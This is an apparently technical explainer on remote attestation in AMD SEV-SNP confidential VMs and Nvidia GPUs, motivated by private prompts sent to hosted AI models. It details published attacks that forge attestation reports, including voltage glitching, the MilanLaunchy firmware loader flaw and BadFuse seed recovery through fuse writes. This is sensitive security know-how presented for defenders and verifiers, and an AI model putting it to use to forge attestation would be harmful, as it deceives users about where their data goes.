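# Remote attestation in confidential computing: how it has been broken, and what it can prove about outsourced AI

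## How a rented server proves what it runs

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and the software it runs. It is part of confidential computing, a group of processor features that prevent whoever operates the machine from accessing a program's data. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud rent out servers with these features, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an introduction for practitioners in *Communications of the ACM*.

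Suppose a user is about to send a private prompt, such as a description of an illness, to a language model on another company's server. Network encryption protects the prompt in transit, and disk encryption protects any stored copy. But the model must process the prompt unencrypted in the server's memory, which the operator of an ordinary cloud machine can read. A software bug, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump could expose the text without the user finding out. Before sending the prompt, the user therefore wants to know whether this server really prevents its operator from reading its memory, and which program will receive the prompt.

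The operator's assurance does not settle either point. Background checks and access audits restrain the operator's staff, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a technical primer from the attestation company Confidential.ai, describes them as administrative controls that do not change the machine's architecture. With attestation, the customer relies instead on the maker of the processor, whose chip signs a statement that the operator should be unable to forge.

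### The confidential VM and its threat model

Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines (VMs). A VM behaves like a computer with its own operating system but shares a physical server with other VMs. Host software called the hypervisor runs the VMs, and on an ordinary server it can read and change everything in their memory and registers. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the memory and protects it from the server's operator.

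AMD's current technology for this purpose is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). AMD introduced it in early 2021 with the third generation of its EPYC server processors. Researchers who study attacks often refer to EPYC generations by AMD's code names, which are Milan for the 7003 series, Genoa for the 9004 series and Turin for the 9005 series. On Milan, SEV-SNP reportedly reduces performance by only about 4% on a standard integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java.

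A threat model specifies which attackers a design must withstand and which components it relies on. For the first two versions of SEV, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have exploitable bugs but was not malicious. AMD (2020), the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, dropped that assumption. It treated the hypervisor, device drivers, other VMs, plug-in devices and the host's BIOS as fully untrusted, and allowed for several of them working together. The host's BIOS is the motherboard firmware, now usually UEFI, that helps configure the server before the hypervisor loads. A confidential VM also has its own UEFI firmware, commonly an open-source program called OVMF, which is part of the VM's image and is trusted.

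In this model, the hostile hypervisor decides which physical memory backs the VM, pauses and resumes the VM, delivers its interrupts and controls the devices presented to it. It can also prevent the VM from running at all. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, because nothing on the chip can stop whoever controls the server's power from turning it off.

The user has to trust the processor chip, the firmware that AMD signs for it, and the VM image. Trusting the chip means trusting that AMD's factories built in no backdoor and that the company keeps its root keys safe. The user also has to trust the software in the image, because the hardware of a confidential VM shields a program from outside interference but doesn't fix security holes in the program itself.

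The encryption protects against the theft of memory chips for later analysis, but AMD placed attacks on the memory bus of a running server out of scope because it said they were very complex and required considerable local access and resources. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware, so a user who is protected from the company's hypervisor must still trust the company not to tamper with the server. This is a large concession for a user who is only worried about the operator. AMD also does not undertake to prevent most side channels, which leak information through timing, shared caches and patterns of memory access.

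### Encrypted memory and the reverse map table

Data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches. An engine in the chip's memory controller encrypts every write to the memory modules and decrypts every read. Each confidential VM has its own random AES key, which the hardware selects using a number sent with each memory access. A hypervisor that reads the VM's memory gets ciphertext.

The engine mixes the physical address into the encryption, so the same data at two addresses gives different ciphertexts, and an attacker gains nothing useful by copying an encrypted block to another address. But the engine does not mix in anything that changes with time. The same data written twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value returns, and old ciphertext put back at its old address decrypts without error. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding feature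 counters the first weakness by stopping the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. AMD's overview of its processor generations lists the feature from the EPYC 8005 series onwards.

Putting back old data is one of several tricks that encryption alone does not prevent. A VM (the "guest", in the technical vocabulary) uses its own numbering of memory, and the hypervisor maintains the tables that translate these guest addresses into physical ones. A hostile hypervisor could

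- restore an old copy of a page, so that the VM works with stale data;
- overwrite a page with junk;
- map two guest pages onto one physical page, so that writes to one corrupt the other;
- switch the physical page behind a guest address while the VM runs.

These are dangerous because software inside the VM then acts on wrong values, with results that AMD describes as hard to predict. None of them directly reveals anything.

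The reverse map table (RMP) is designed to stop all four. It has one 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory, recording the page's owner, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the VM has accepted it. At the end of address translation, the processor checks the entry for all writes, including the hypervisor's, and for a VM's reads of its own private pages. It doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because encryption already covers those. Software can't write to the table directly and can change entries only through special processor instructions or the secure processor, a separate core on the chip.

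The table helps a VM detect when the hypervisor switches one of its pages. Suppose the VM has stored a secret at guest address A, which maps to physical page X. The hypervisor assigns physical page Y to the same VM and address, and changes the translation so that A maps to Y. Assigning a page always clears its mark of acceptance, which only the VM can set again. When the VM next reads A, the processor finds the right owner and address in the entry for Y, but no mark, and raises an exception. The VM has already accepted a page at A, so it can infer that someone has moved its memory, and it should stop. This last step depends on the VM's software. If the VM accepts a page at A a second time, the hypervisor can alternate freely between X and Y.

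AMD's resulting guarantee is that a VM reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote there or gets an exception. This guarantee depends on the table, which is stored in the ordinary memory modules outside the chip and so must also cover the memory that holds it. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the chip's firmware checks during set-up that the table is "large enough to protect itself". An attacker who alters the table or interferes with its set-up removes the integrity protection from every confidential VM on the server.

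### The secure processor, the guest context page and debug mode

The secure processor is a small Arm core on the AMD chip, separate from the main cores. AMD's documents call it the PSP or the ASP. It starts before the main cores, runs its own firmware and holds the keys that everything else depends on. It generates each confidential VM's encryption key and loads it into the memory controller by a route the hypervisor cannot access. It also handles the VM's launch and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot inspect its internal state.

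The secure processor keeps a record of each confidential VM in a guest context page. The record includes the VM's encryption key, its measurement (a cryptographic hash of what the secure processor loaded into the VM at launch), its policy, and the keys for messages between the VM and the secure processor. The hypervisor donates this page from ordinary memory. Encryption keeps the hypervisor from reading the record, and the page's status in the reverse map table keeps the hypervisor from writing to it. The write protection is important for attestation because the measurement and policy in a report come from this record, so anyone who can change the page can change what the chip signs.

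The policy is a set of options that the VM's owner chooses and that stay fixed for the life of the VM. They include the oldest acceptable firmware interface, whether the VM may move to another server, and whether ciphertext hiding is required. Another option permits debug mode, which lets the hypervisor have the secure processor decrypt any 4 KB piece of the VM's private memory. A companion command encrypts data supplied by the host and writes it into pages in certain transitional states. Developers need these functions to find faults in their software, but debug mode removes the confidentiality that the rest of the design gives a VM with secrets in it. The only barrier is the firmware's policy check, which rejects the command if debug mode is not permitted.

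### One report, from launch to the release of a secret

The process starts before the VM runs. The hypervisor passes the VM's initial contents to the secure processor page by page, and the secure processor extends the measurement with each one. AMD's specification defines the update as a chain of SHA-384 hashes. Leaving out some housekeeping fields, the rule is

Dᵢ = SHA-384( Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ SHA-384(contentsᵢ) ‖ typeᵢ ‖ permissionsᵢ ‖ addressᵢ )

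where D₀ is zero, the sign ‖ joins the items end to end, and the last D is the measurement. Because each value feeds into the next, one changed byte gives a different result, and so does the same page at another address or the same set of pages in another order. A few pages enter the chain by type and address only, with zeros in place of their contents. One of them is the secrets page, on which the secure processor leaves fresh random keys for the VM. Had the designers included those keys, the measurement would differ at every launch and nobody could compute the expected value in advance.

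How much software the measurement covers depends on how the VM starts. In a common arrangement, it covers the VM's own UEFI firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system that the kernel unpacks into memory, the kernel's command line and the starting state of the processor. In another, the hypervisor supplies only the firmware, which then starts the rest from an encrypted disk. Neither measurement covers what the VM loads later from a disk or over the network. A developer can extend the coverage by including a disk image's hash in the measurement and having the kernel check every block against it. Whether such checks cover an AI model's weights depends on how the operator has built the service.

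To catch a modified image before it runs, an owner can add an identity block, a signed statement of the expected measurement and policy. The secure processor compares these with the actual values at the end of the launch and refuses to start the VM if they differ. Without an identity block, a modified image runs and goes undetected until someone checks a report.

Once the VM is running, the client sends it a random value. Software in the VM then asks the secure processor for an attestation report and includes 64 bytes it chooses. Those bytes can carry the client's random value, the hash of a public key the VM has just generated, or a hash of both together. The request travels through the hypervisor, but the VM encrypts it with a key from the secrets page and gives it a sequence number, so the hypervisor can drop the request but cannot read, alter or replay it.

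The secure processor then assembles a report of about one kilobyte. Apart from the 64 bytes, it contains

- the measurement and the policy;
- the TCB version, that is, the version numbers of the firmware and microcode on which the protection depends;
- several facts about the platform, such as whether ciphertext hiding is active;
- an identifier of the chip, unless the host has masked it.

AMD's January 2025 specification describes version 3 of the attestation report format. Asad and colleagues describe version 5, which adds a record of the security fixes active at launch and when the report was generated.

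The chip normally signs with its VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), which is unique to one chip and one TCB version and which the chip derives from secrets fixed in it at manufacture. For cloud companies that prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using, AMD offers a substitute, the VLEK, which it derives from a secret it keeps for each enrolled company.

The report now goes to the verifier, the party that checks it and decides whether to trust the machine. This may be an app on the user's own device or a server the VM's owner runs elsewhere. The verifier downloads the certificate for the VCEK from AMD's key distribution service. An intermediate AMD key has signed that certificate, and AMD's root key has signed the intermediate key's certificate. The verifier should already have its own copy of the root key. If it downloads the root key each time, an attacker on the network can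 substitute a false one and build a false chain of certificates beneath it.

A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. An attacker can buy a genuine chip and run anything on it, so the verifier also compares the report's contents with the values it expects.

| What the verifier checks | What it requires | What a pass excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | An unbroken chain to AMD's root key, with no revoked certificate | Software that imitates an AMD chip and signs with a key of its own |
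| Signature | A match with the full contents of the report | Changes to any field after signing |
| The 64 bytes from the VM | The client's random value, and the hash of the VM's public key if the service uses one | An old report, or a report that the VM made for another purpose |
| Measurement | The hash expected for the published image | A different or altered image at launch |
| Policy | Debug mode off, other switches as agreed | A host with permission to decrypt the VM's memory through the secure processor |
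| TCB version | At least the verifier's minimum | Firmware and microcode with flaws that AMD fixed before that minimum |
| Platform facts | For example, ciphertext hiding on and the start-up test of memory addresses complete | A server that lacks protections the verifier insists on |

Each of these exclusions is narrow. The measurement check is the easiest to misread, because a measurement identifies an image without showing whether it is safe. If the image has a backdoor, the secure processor still measures it accurately and the report is still valid. For the comparison to mean anything, someone has to publish the software and someone has to inspect it. The build also has to be reproducible to the last byte, since a single differing timestamp changes the hash. When the source is closed, the verifier learns only that a particular binary was loaded.

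The minimum TCB version protects against flaws that AMD already knows about. A verifier that sets no minimum would accept a report from firmware with a published vulnerability. The hypervisor may have reports signed under an older version than the one installed, so that customers have time to fetch new certificates after an update, but it may never have them signed under a newer one.

AMD's specification also lets the host request a signed report about a VM on its server without the VM's involvement. In such a report, the firmware fills the 64-byte field with zeros. It also sets the field that normally gives the requester's privilege level inside the VM to a value no VM can produce. The signature is still genuine, so a verifier that checked only the signature and the measurement could mistake the report for a live answer from the VM.

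If everything matches, the verifier releases a secret. In the example in *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, the secret is the key to the VM's encrypted disk, which the VM needs to finish starting. For the user with the private prompt, the secret is the prompt. The user encrypts it with the VM's public key, whose hash is in the report, so in principle only the attested VM can read it. Whether the connection actually ends inside that VM depends on how carefully the service has tied the connection to the VM.

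### Intel's quote and Nvidia's separate report

Intel's technology for confidential VMs is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). Like AMD's, it encrypts each VM's memory under a separate key and treats the hypervisor as hostile. Intel calls its signed report a quote. According to Asad and colleagues, processor makers' designs differ mostly in names and in details of the firmware interface. All have a hardware root of trust, a measured launch and a verifier that compares the result with expected values. The reverse map table and the VCEK are specific to AMD. AMD and Intel also sign the report in different places, which affects how a signing key can leak. AMD uses a separate secure processor, whereas Intel uses a protected program on the main cores, and that program's data passes through the server's encrypted memory.

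Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which neither AMD's report nor Intel's quote covers by default. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its H100 GPU but has published few specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the mode works, drawing on patents, talks, the open-source driver and experiments. The mode requires a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor. Software in the VM and a controller on the GPU agree on encryption keys, and all traffic between the two then crosses the server encrypted. The GPU's own memory stays unencrypted. Nvidia relies on access controls to keep the host out of it, and considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the memory inside.

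The GPU has its own root of trust and signs its own report, which contains the device's identity, measurements of its firmware and its current security settings. This report doesn't cover the VM that sends the GPU its work, and the processor's report doesn't show whether the GPU's firmware is sound or its confidential mode is on. A user who wants assurance about a model on a GPU therefore needs both reports. Usually, an agent inside the VM checks the GPU's report before any sensitive data is sent to the GPU. If that agent is part of the measured image, the VM's measurement shows that the check is present. The combined evidence must also establish that the GPU in one report is attached to the VM in the other.

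*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in February 2026, examined 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators and found that 42 rely heavily on the host processor's confidential-computing features. In those designs, a forged report from the processor also undermines the assurance about the accelerator.

### What a valid report asserts

When an SEV-SNP report has passed every check, and provided that AMD's keys and firmware are sound, the verifier may conclude the following:

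- A genuine AMD chip with SEV-SNP produced the report.
- The chip signed it under the stated TCB version.
- The chip launched the VM from the exact contents that the measurement identifies, under the stated policy.
- Software in that VM supplied the 64 bytes.

All but the last of these concern the chip or the moment of launch. The measurement does not change after launch, so if an attacker breaks into the VM an hour later through a flaw in its software, every subsequent report still carries the same measurement and passes the same comparison. The report also does not show that the program behaves as its publisher claims, or that nothing leaks through side channels.

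The attestation report also does not show where the machine is. The chip identifier distinguishes one processor from all others, and AMD's certificate confirms that AMD made it, but neither records who bought the processor or where it runs. A VLEK signature links the report only to a cloud company that has enrolled with AMD. A server in a guarded data centre and one on a workbench can produce reports that pass the same checks if they have the same chip model, firmware and VM image.

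## BadFuse: stealing the key that signs AMD's reports

A verifier trusts an SEV-SNP report because only the chip should hold the private key that signs it. Anyone who copies that key can forge a report. The forger fills in the values that the verifier expects, adds the hash of their own public key and signs the report. It passes every check, and the user from the earlier example encrypts the private prompt with the forger's public key, so the forger can read it. The machine that receives the prompt doesn't need memory encryption or an AMD processor.

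In 2019, researchers published the first theft of a key that signs AMD's reports. AMD then redesigned the key so that a theft from outdated firmware would not endanger servers running newer firmware. BadFuse, an attack from May 2026, defeats the redesign on the EPYC Milan generation using only software.

### One key for the life of the chip

The first versions of SEV signed with a Chip Endorsement Key, or CEK. Each chip computed its CEK from a 32-byte secret stored in its fuses, which are one-time switches in the silicon. AMD certified the matching public key. A chip's CEK never changed, whatever firmware the chip ran.

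Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, showed why this was dangerous. On Naples, the first EPYC generation, a bug in how the secure processor checked the signature on its own firmware let them load modified firmware and read the CEK out of three chips. As proof, they signed their paper's title with a stolen key, so that anyone could check the signature against AMD's certificate.

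AMD had already fixed the bug, but the secure processor would still load any firmware that AMD had ever signed, including the faulty versions. An attacker could reinstall an old version, take the key and then update the firmware again, and the key would still be valid. Some motherboards let the attacker do this remotely. AMD told the researchers that it could make chips reject everything signed with the old firmware key. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. Rejecting the old firmware would not have invalidated a CEK that had already been stolen.

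The stolen key did not have to come from the victim's server. A dishonest cloud company could take a key from one SEV chip, run its customers' VMs on ordinary machines and charge them for protection. This would save memory, because a hypervisor that can read its VMs can merge identical pages. A rogue administrator could use the key to pose as the destination for a VM that was moving between servers. If the VM's policy allowed such moves, the secure processor on the victim's server would export the VM's memory in a form the administrator could decrypt, even if that server's firmware had no flaw. An attacker who ran modified firmware on the victim's server did not need a stolen key, because that firmware could ignore the policy and enable debug mode for any VM.

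Buhren and colleagues argued that AMD should expect firmware bugs and design the key to survive them. They proposed deriving the key partly from the firmware's version numbers. A key taken from old firmware would then not match the certificate for new firmware, and a customer could insist on the new firmware. AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP.

### The versioned key

The new key is the VCEK. Each piece of firmware it depends on has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious vulnerability. The calculation of the key starts from a root seed in the chip's fuses. Only the boot ROM, the unchangeable program that the secure processor runs first, is supposed to read this seed.

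Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the calculation by reverse engineering. The boot ROM turns the root seed into a secret s₂₅₅, which belongs to version 255. Each step down to a lower version applies the hash function SHA-384 once:

sᵥ₋₁ = SHA-384( sᵥ )

The secret for version v is therefore s₂₅₅ hashed 255 − v times. A computer can calculate a hash quickly, but it has no practical way to recover the input from the result.

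Suppose the firmware is at version 3. Its secret is s₂₅₅ hashed 252 times. Hashing that secret again gives the secret for version 2, then version 1, then version 0. The firmware cannot compute the secret for version 4, which is s₂₅₅ hashed 251 times, because it would have to reverse a hash. Anyone who holds s₂₅₅ can hash it as many times as needed to get the secret for any version, including those that AMD has not written yet.

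Firmware has to be able to derive the signing keys for older versions, because AMD lets a server sign under an older version after an update. The scheme only has to stop firmware from deriving the keys for newer versions. If an attacker breaks version 3 and AMD releases version 4, a verifier that requires version 4 should be safe from everything the attacker found.

A TCB version includes several version numbers, so the boot ROM and the firmware repeat the procedure for each component. When the boot ROM has reached the right secret for the bootloader, the first updatable program on the secure processor, it puts eight zero bytes in front and hashes once more:

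t₂₅₅ = SHA-384( eight zero bytes ‖ sᵥ )

This value starts the chain for the next component. Without the zero bytes, it would equal sᵥ₋₁, and the two chains would overlap. The CPU's microcode is the last component, and the firmware derives the private signing key from the final secret.

An attacker who has broken bootloader version 2 can continue the calculation with any version numbers for the later components, and so can produce a valid key for bootloader 2 with microcode 255. Buhren and Krachenfels do not count this as a flaw, because the key still reveals the old bootloader. But a verifier that checked only the microcode number would accept the report, so it must set a minimum version for each component. It must also check the signature against the certificate for exactly the versions that the report claims, because the hash chain does not protect a client that only reads the numbers.

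### The glitch that reached version 255

The VCEK depends on a number in the header of each firmware file, not on the code in the file. Only AMD's signature ties the number to the code, and Buhren and Krachenfels exploited this.

Before the secure processor loads its firmware, the boot ROM reads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares its hash with a value stored in the ROM. The researchers briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during this comparison. This occasionally caused the boot ROM to accept their own public key instead, and it then ran whatever they had signed.

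The equipment was a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. The researchers attacked one processor from each of three core designs: Zen 1 (Naples), Zen 2 (Rome) and Zen 3 (Milan). With the best settings, 0.197% of attempts succeeded on the Zen 1 chip and 0.129% on the Zen 3 chip. An attempt took about three seconds, and the average time to a success was 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Finding the right timing for a new chip took longer, but the first success always came within six hours.

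On the Milan chip, the researchers gave their own firmware the version number 255. The boot ROM applied no downward hashes for that number and provided values from the top of the chain. The researchers used these values to calculate valid VCEKs for every combination of versions. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to comment officially on the attack.

AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes physical tampering. But guarding a data centre does little to stop this attack, because an attacker can buy an EPYC processor, glitch it on a workbench and use the stolen key against VMs elsewhere.

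As a remedy, Buhren and Krachenfels proposed that the boot ROM mix a hash of the firmware's code into the secret, in place of the version number. Malicious firmware would then receive only secrets that depend on its own code, which it could not use to forge anything else. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security, and servers could no longer sign under an older version.

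### MilanLaunchy: an AMD signature on code that AMD never wrote

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, obtained the same root seed on Milan without touching the hardware. Their attacker controls all the host's software and can rewrite the flash chip that holds the firmware, usually through the server's remote-management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker. Shen and Qin tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors in a Tyan server board running Ubuntu 22.04, and wrote to the flash chip through the board's own management controller.

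Shen and Qin's method has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. It exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in November 2021 with almost no technical detail. CIRCL's *cve-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to "insufficient verification of the integrity of decrypted image". Shen and Qin were the first to show that an attacker could use it in practice.

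AMD encrypted the early Milan firmware. The boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted file, decrypts the file and runs the result. The signature proves that the encrypted file came from AMD, but the code that runs also depends on the decryption key, which is stored on the same flash chip. An attacker who replaces that key changes the code that runs without invalidating the signature. AMD added a check on the key, but it relies on a secret that is identical in all Milan processors, so anyone who extracts the secret from one processor can pass the check on every other.

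Decrypting with a wrong key produces data that looks random. The attacker tries wrong keys until the data happens to begin with one useful instruction. An instruction for the secure processor is 32 bits long, so the search takes about 2³² tries, or a few minutes of computing on average. Getting a second useful instruction as well would take about 2⁶⁴ tries, which is impractical. One instruction is enough if it jumps to code already in memory, and the attacker can put code there because the boot ROM does not erase a firmware image it has rejected. The server then starts up normally, with the attacker's bootloader on its secure processor.

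AMD responded in 2021 by no longer distributing encrypted Milan firmware and by raising the bootloader's security version number. Shen and Qin found both changes in MilanPI 1.0.0.3, a release of the firmware package that AMD supplies to server makers. AMD lists that release as the first safe one, but CIRCL's entry lists every version before 1.0.0.4 as affected. Neither change removes the flaw. AMD cannot alter the boot ROM of a finished chip, and Milan chips still run old bootloaders, so an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware.

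The hash chain limits the damage. When the old bootloader runs, the boot ROM derives only the secret for its low version number, and the attacker cannot use that to calculate the secrets for higher versions. Any report signed with the resulting key shows the old version, and a verifier that requires a sensible minimum version rejects it. Shen and Qin agree that AMD's fix works against MilanLaunchy on its own.

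### BadFuse: secrets that software can overwrite but not read

The second part of the attack obtains the root seed. Milan stores the seed in 256 fuses, one bit per fuse. Each fuse starts as 0, and a high-voltage pulse permanently changes it to 1. Once the boot ROM has read the seed, it closes a hardware latch that blocks further reading until the power goes off. Shen and Qin tested the latch by trying to read the seed from their hijacked bootloader, and got only zeros.

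The latch does not cover writes to fuses, which go through separate hardware. AMD's bootloader can write to fuses so that server makers can permanently bind a processor to their own boards. The researchers found that the same function could also write to the fuses that hold secrets. They could not tell whether Milan lacks write protection for those fuses or has it switched off by default. They used this gap to develop two independent ways to recover the seed.

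One way to steal the key is to replace AMD as the authority that signs firmware. Milan has an undocumented set of fuses for the hash of an alternative public key. If they contain anything other than zeros, the boot ROM trusts that key over AMD's. The attacker writes the hash of their own key into these fuses and uses that key to sign firmware with version number 255. The boot ROM then gives this firmware the top of the hash chain, as it did in the 2021 glitching attack.

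The other way is to recover the seed one bit at a time, without reading it. The attacker sets one fuse to 1, switches the server off and on, and compares the new VCEK with the previous one. If the VCEK is different, the seed has changed, so the fuse was 0 before; if it is the same, the fuse was already 1.

A seed of four bits shows the whole procedure. Say it is 0110.

| Fuse set to 1 | Seed before | Seed after | VCEK | Original bit |
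|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0110 | 1110 | Changes | 0 |
| Second | 1110 | 1110 | Stays the same | 1 |
| Third | 1110 | 1110 | Stays the same | 1 |
| Fourth | 1110 | 1111 | Changes | 0 |

The right-hand column gives the original seed. The hash chain prevents the attacker from calculating the seed from a VCEK, but the attack only requires checking whether two keys are equal. Recovering the seed this way takes 256 rounds, each with a restart, whereas guessing it outright would take up to 2²⁵⁶ tries.

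AMD had designed a safeguard that could have prevented this. Milan has room for error-correction data and a checksum for the seed, and the boot ROM can stop if they do not match. Shen and Qin found that AMD had left both switched off.

The bit-by-bit method destroys the seed in the chip, since every fuse ends up as 1. The chip's own signatures should then no longer match AMD's certificates. But the attacker no longer needs the chip, because the original seed is now in a file and can be used to sign reports on any computer. AMD's certificates for the original seed also remain available. The key distribution service looks up a Milan chip by an identifier that Buhren and Krachenfels established comes from the older CEK secret, which the attack doesn't change.

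Shen and Qin state that the seed even lets them forge reports for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) lets customers prepare for the next update by requesting certificates for version numbers above the current release, although its list of error messages treats such a request as invalid.

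### "No action" and the case against it

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first asked them to keep it confidential until 24 February, then extended the embargo to 12 May because the flaw also affected Threadripper PRO workstation processors. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD answered on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD reasoned that BadFuse is a chain attack because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

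On 12 May AMD published a security brief, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), which calls MilanLaunchy "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021". For Threadripper PRO, which has the same boot ROM but no VCEK, AMD recommends protecting the flash chip from unauthorised changes. The brief does not mention BadFuse, so a customer who relies on it would conclude that a Milan server running MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later is safe.

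AMD is right that BadFuse requires running code on the secure processor and that MilanLaunchy made this possible. Shen and Qin argue that SEV-SNP was meant to withstand such a compromise. AMD's 2020 white paper advertised protection against rollback to older firmware, and the VCEK exists so that an attacker who fully controls an outdated version still cannot pass it off as a current one. They also consider the unprotected fuses a separate flaw, and the one to fix first.

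AMD has the weaker argument, because it cites its 2021 fix for MilanLaunchy as a reason to do nothing about BadFuse, and BadFuse defeats that fix. The fix still let anyone run the old firmware, but it made keys from that firmware useless for claiming a newer version. This protection depends on the root seed staying secret. A BadFuse attacker goes back to the old firmware, extracts the seed and uses it to sign as the newest version.

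It is less clear what AMD could do for chips already in use. Shen and Qin suggest

- removing the option of an alternative firmware-signing key;
- mixing the signing key or the firmware's code into the VCEK;
- adding write protection for the secret fuses;
- enforcing the error correction and the checksum.

Most of these would require a new boot ROM or new silicon. If Milan has a write protection that is switched off, AMD might still be able to activate it, but neither side has established this. AMD could at least tell verifiers that the version number in a Milan report no longer proves which firmware is running.

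### Newer chips

MilanLaunchy does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, the core designs of Genoa and Turin. The signature on these chips still covers the encrypted file, but AMD added a hash of the decrypted code to the signed header. The secure processor checks the decrypted code against this hash, and code decrypted with the wrong key fails this check. Zen 1 was also safe, but for a different reason. Shen and Qin compared the designs as follows.

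| Design | What AMD's signature covers | Separate check of the decrypted code | Open to MilanLaunchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | Header and decrypted code | Not needed | No |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | Header and encrypted code | None | Yes |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Header and encrypted code | Hash in the signed header | No |

This protects the newer chips from one way of running code on the secure processor, but there are others. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin with fixes from December 2025, covers one that requires physical access and lists the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series alongside Milan. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unknown whether an attacker who could run code on a newer chip's secure processor could also write to its secret fuses.

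### What a verifier can still do about Milan

Verifiers normally respond to a firmware flaw by requiring a higher minimum TCB version. For example, when researchers found that attackers could load their own microcode into EPYC processors, AMD released an update and told customers to confirm it was installed by checking the microcode version. A version check does not stop someone who holds a Milan root seed, because they can sign reports for any version the verifier requires.

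Revocation also does little to help. AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates for each processor generation, identified by serial number, but it gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, so the list cannot single out one stolen key. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a compromised chip, but it would first have to learn of the theft, and certificates already issued are valid for seven years. Revoking the intermediate key for Milan would work, but it would also disqualify every Milan server.

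A verifier can achieve the same result itself by rejecting all reports from Milan chips. Each generation has its own AMD root key, except the EPYC 8004 series, which shares Genoa's, and the certificate for each VCEK also names the product. A forger with a Milan seed can obtain certificates only under the Milan root, so a verifier that accepts only the Genoa and Turin roots rejects the forged report, whatever version is written in it. This is a problem for users whose cloud company offers only Milan servers.

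Users who must keep using Milan processors could accept reports only from chips on a list of known identifiers. Each VCEK certificate contains its chip's identifier, so a forged report has to contain the identifier of the chip whose seed the attacker stole. The list would stop an outsider who bought a processor to extract its seed, but not the cloud company's own staff, who could extract the seed from a server on the list.

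### The cloud company's key

The processor signs some reports with a VLEK, AMD's substitute for the VCEK. Roth (2024), in a note on a Linux kernel change, explains that the VM can choose between the two keys. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) states that each combination of cloud company and processor generation has a different 256-bit seed for its VLEKs. A hash chain again ties each key to one TCB version. The cloud company fetches the key from AMD and loads it into its servers.

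The VLEK does not come from the chip's fuses, but it is no safer from BadFuse than the VCEK of the chip that receives it. AMD sends the VLEK to the secure processor through a host that the user does not trust, and Shen and Qin point out that the VCEK secures this transfer. Someone who has the chip's root seed and can intercept the delivery should be able to unwrap the VLEK, although Shen and Qin do not report having tried.

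An outsider attacking their own processor would not obtain a VLEK, because AMD supplies VLEKs only to enrolled companies. An insider at such a company would gain more from stealing a VLEK than from stealing a single VCEK. The VLEK certificate names the company but contains no chip identifier, so the stolen key could sign for any of the company's servers of that generation at that TCB version, and a verifier could not detect the forgery by checking a list of known chips. The certificate does name the processor generation, so a verifier that rejects Milan processors can also reject Milan VLEKs.

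## Fabricked, Mior and related attacks: corrupting the start-up of AMD's memory protection

An attacker who cannot steal the key that signs AMD's reports may still change what the secure processor signs. A report's measurement and policy come from the guest context page, which only the reverse map table protects from writes by the hypervisor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that bypassed this protection. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior corrupt the table while the server is setting it up. BreakFAST and Staleus interfere with the secure processor's access to memory.

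None of the five attacks needs the signing key. A genuine AMD processor signs the forged reports, so a verifier that checks the certificates and the signature finds nothing wrong.

### A table that has to protect itself

The reverse map table takes up about 0.4% of memory, which is 16 GB on a server with 4 TB. That is far too much to store on the chip (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025, *RMPocalypse*), so the table is in ordinary memory and its own entries have to protect it. These entries mark the table's pages as reserved for firmware, and the processor blocks the hypervisor's writes to them as it would for any other protected page.

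This only works once the table is fully set up. Until then, the hypervisor can write to the table's memory as freely as to any other memory, so something else has to protect it.

The hypervisor begins the set-up by reserving memory for the table and sending a command to the secure processor. The secure processor first checks the server's settings, for example that all the main cores agree on which addresses belong to memory and which to devices. It should then put up two temporary barriers. One stops the main cores from issuing writes to the table's memory. The other, at the memory controller, discards any such write that gets that far. The secure processor writes the table while both barriers are in place. It then turns on the table's own checks and lifts the barrier at the memory controller.

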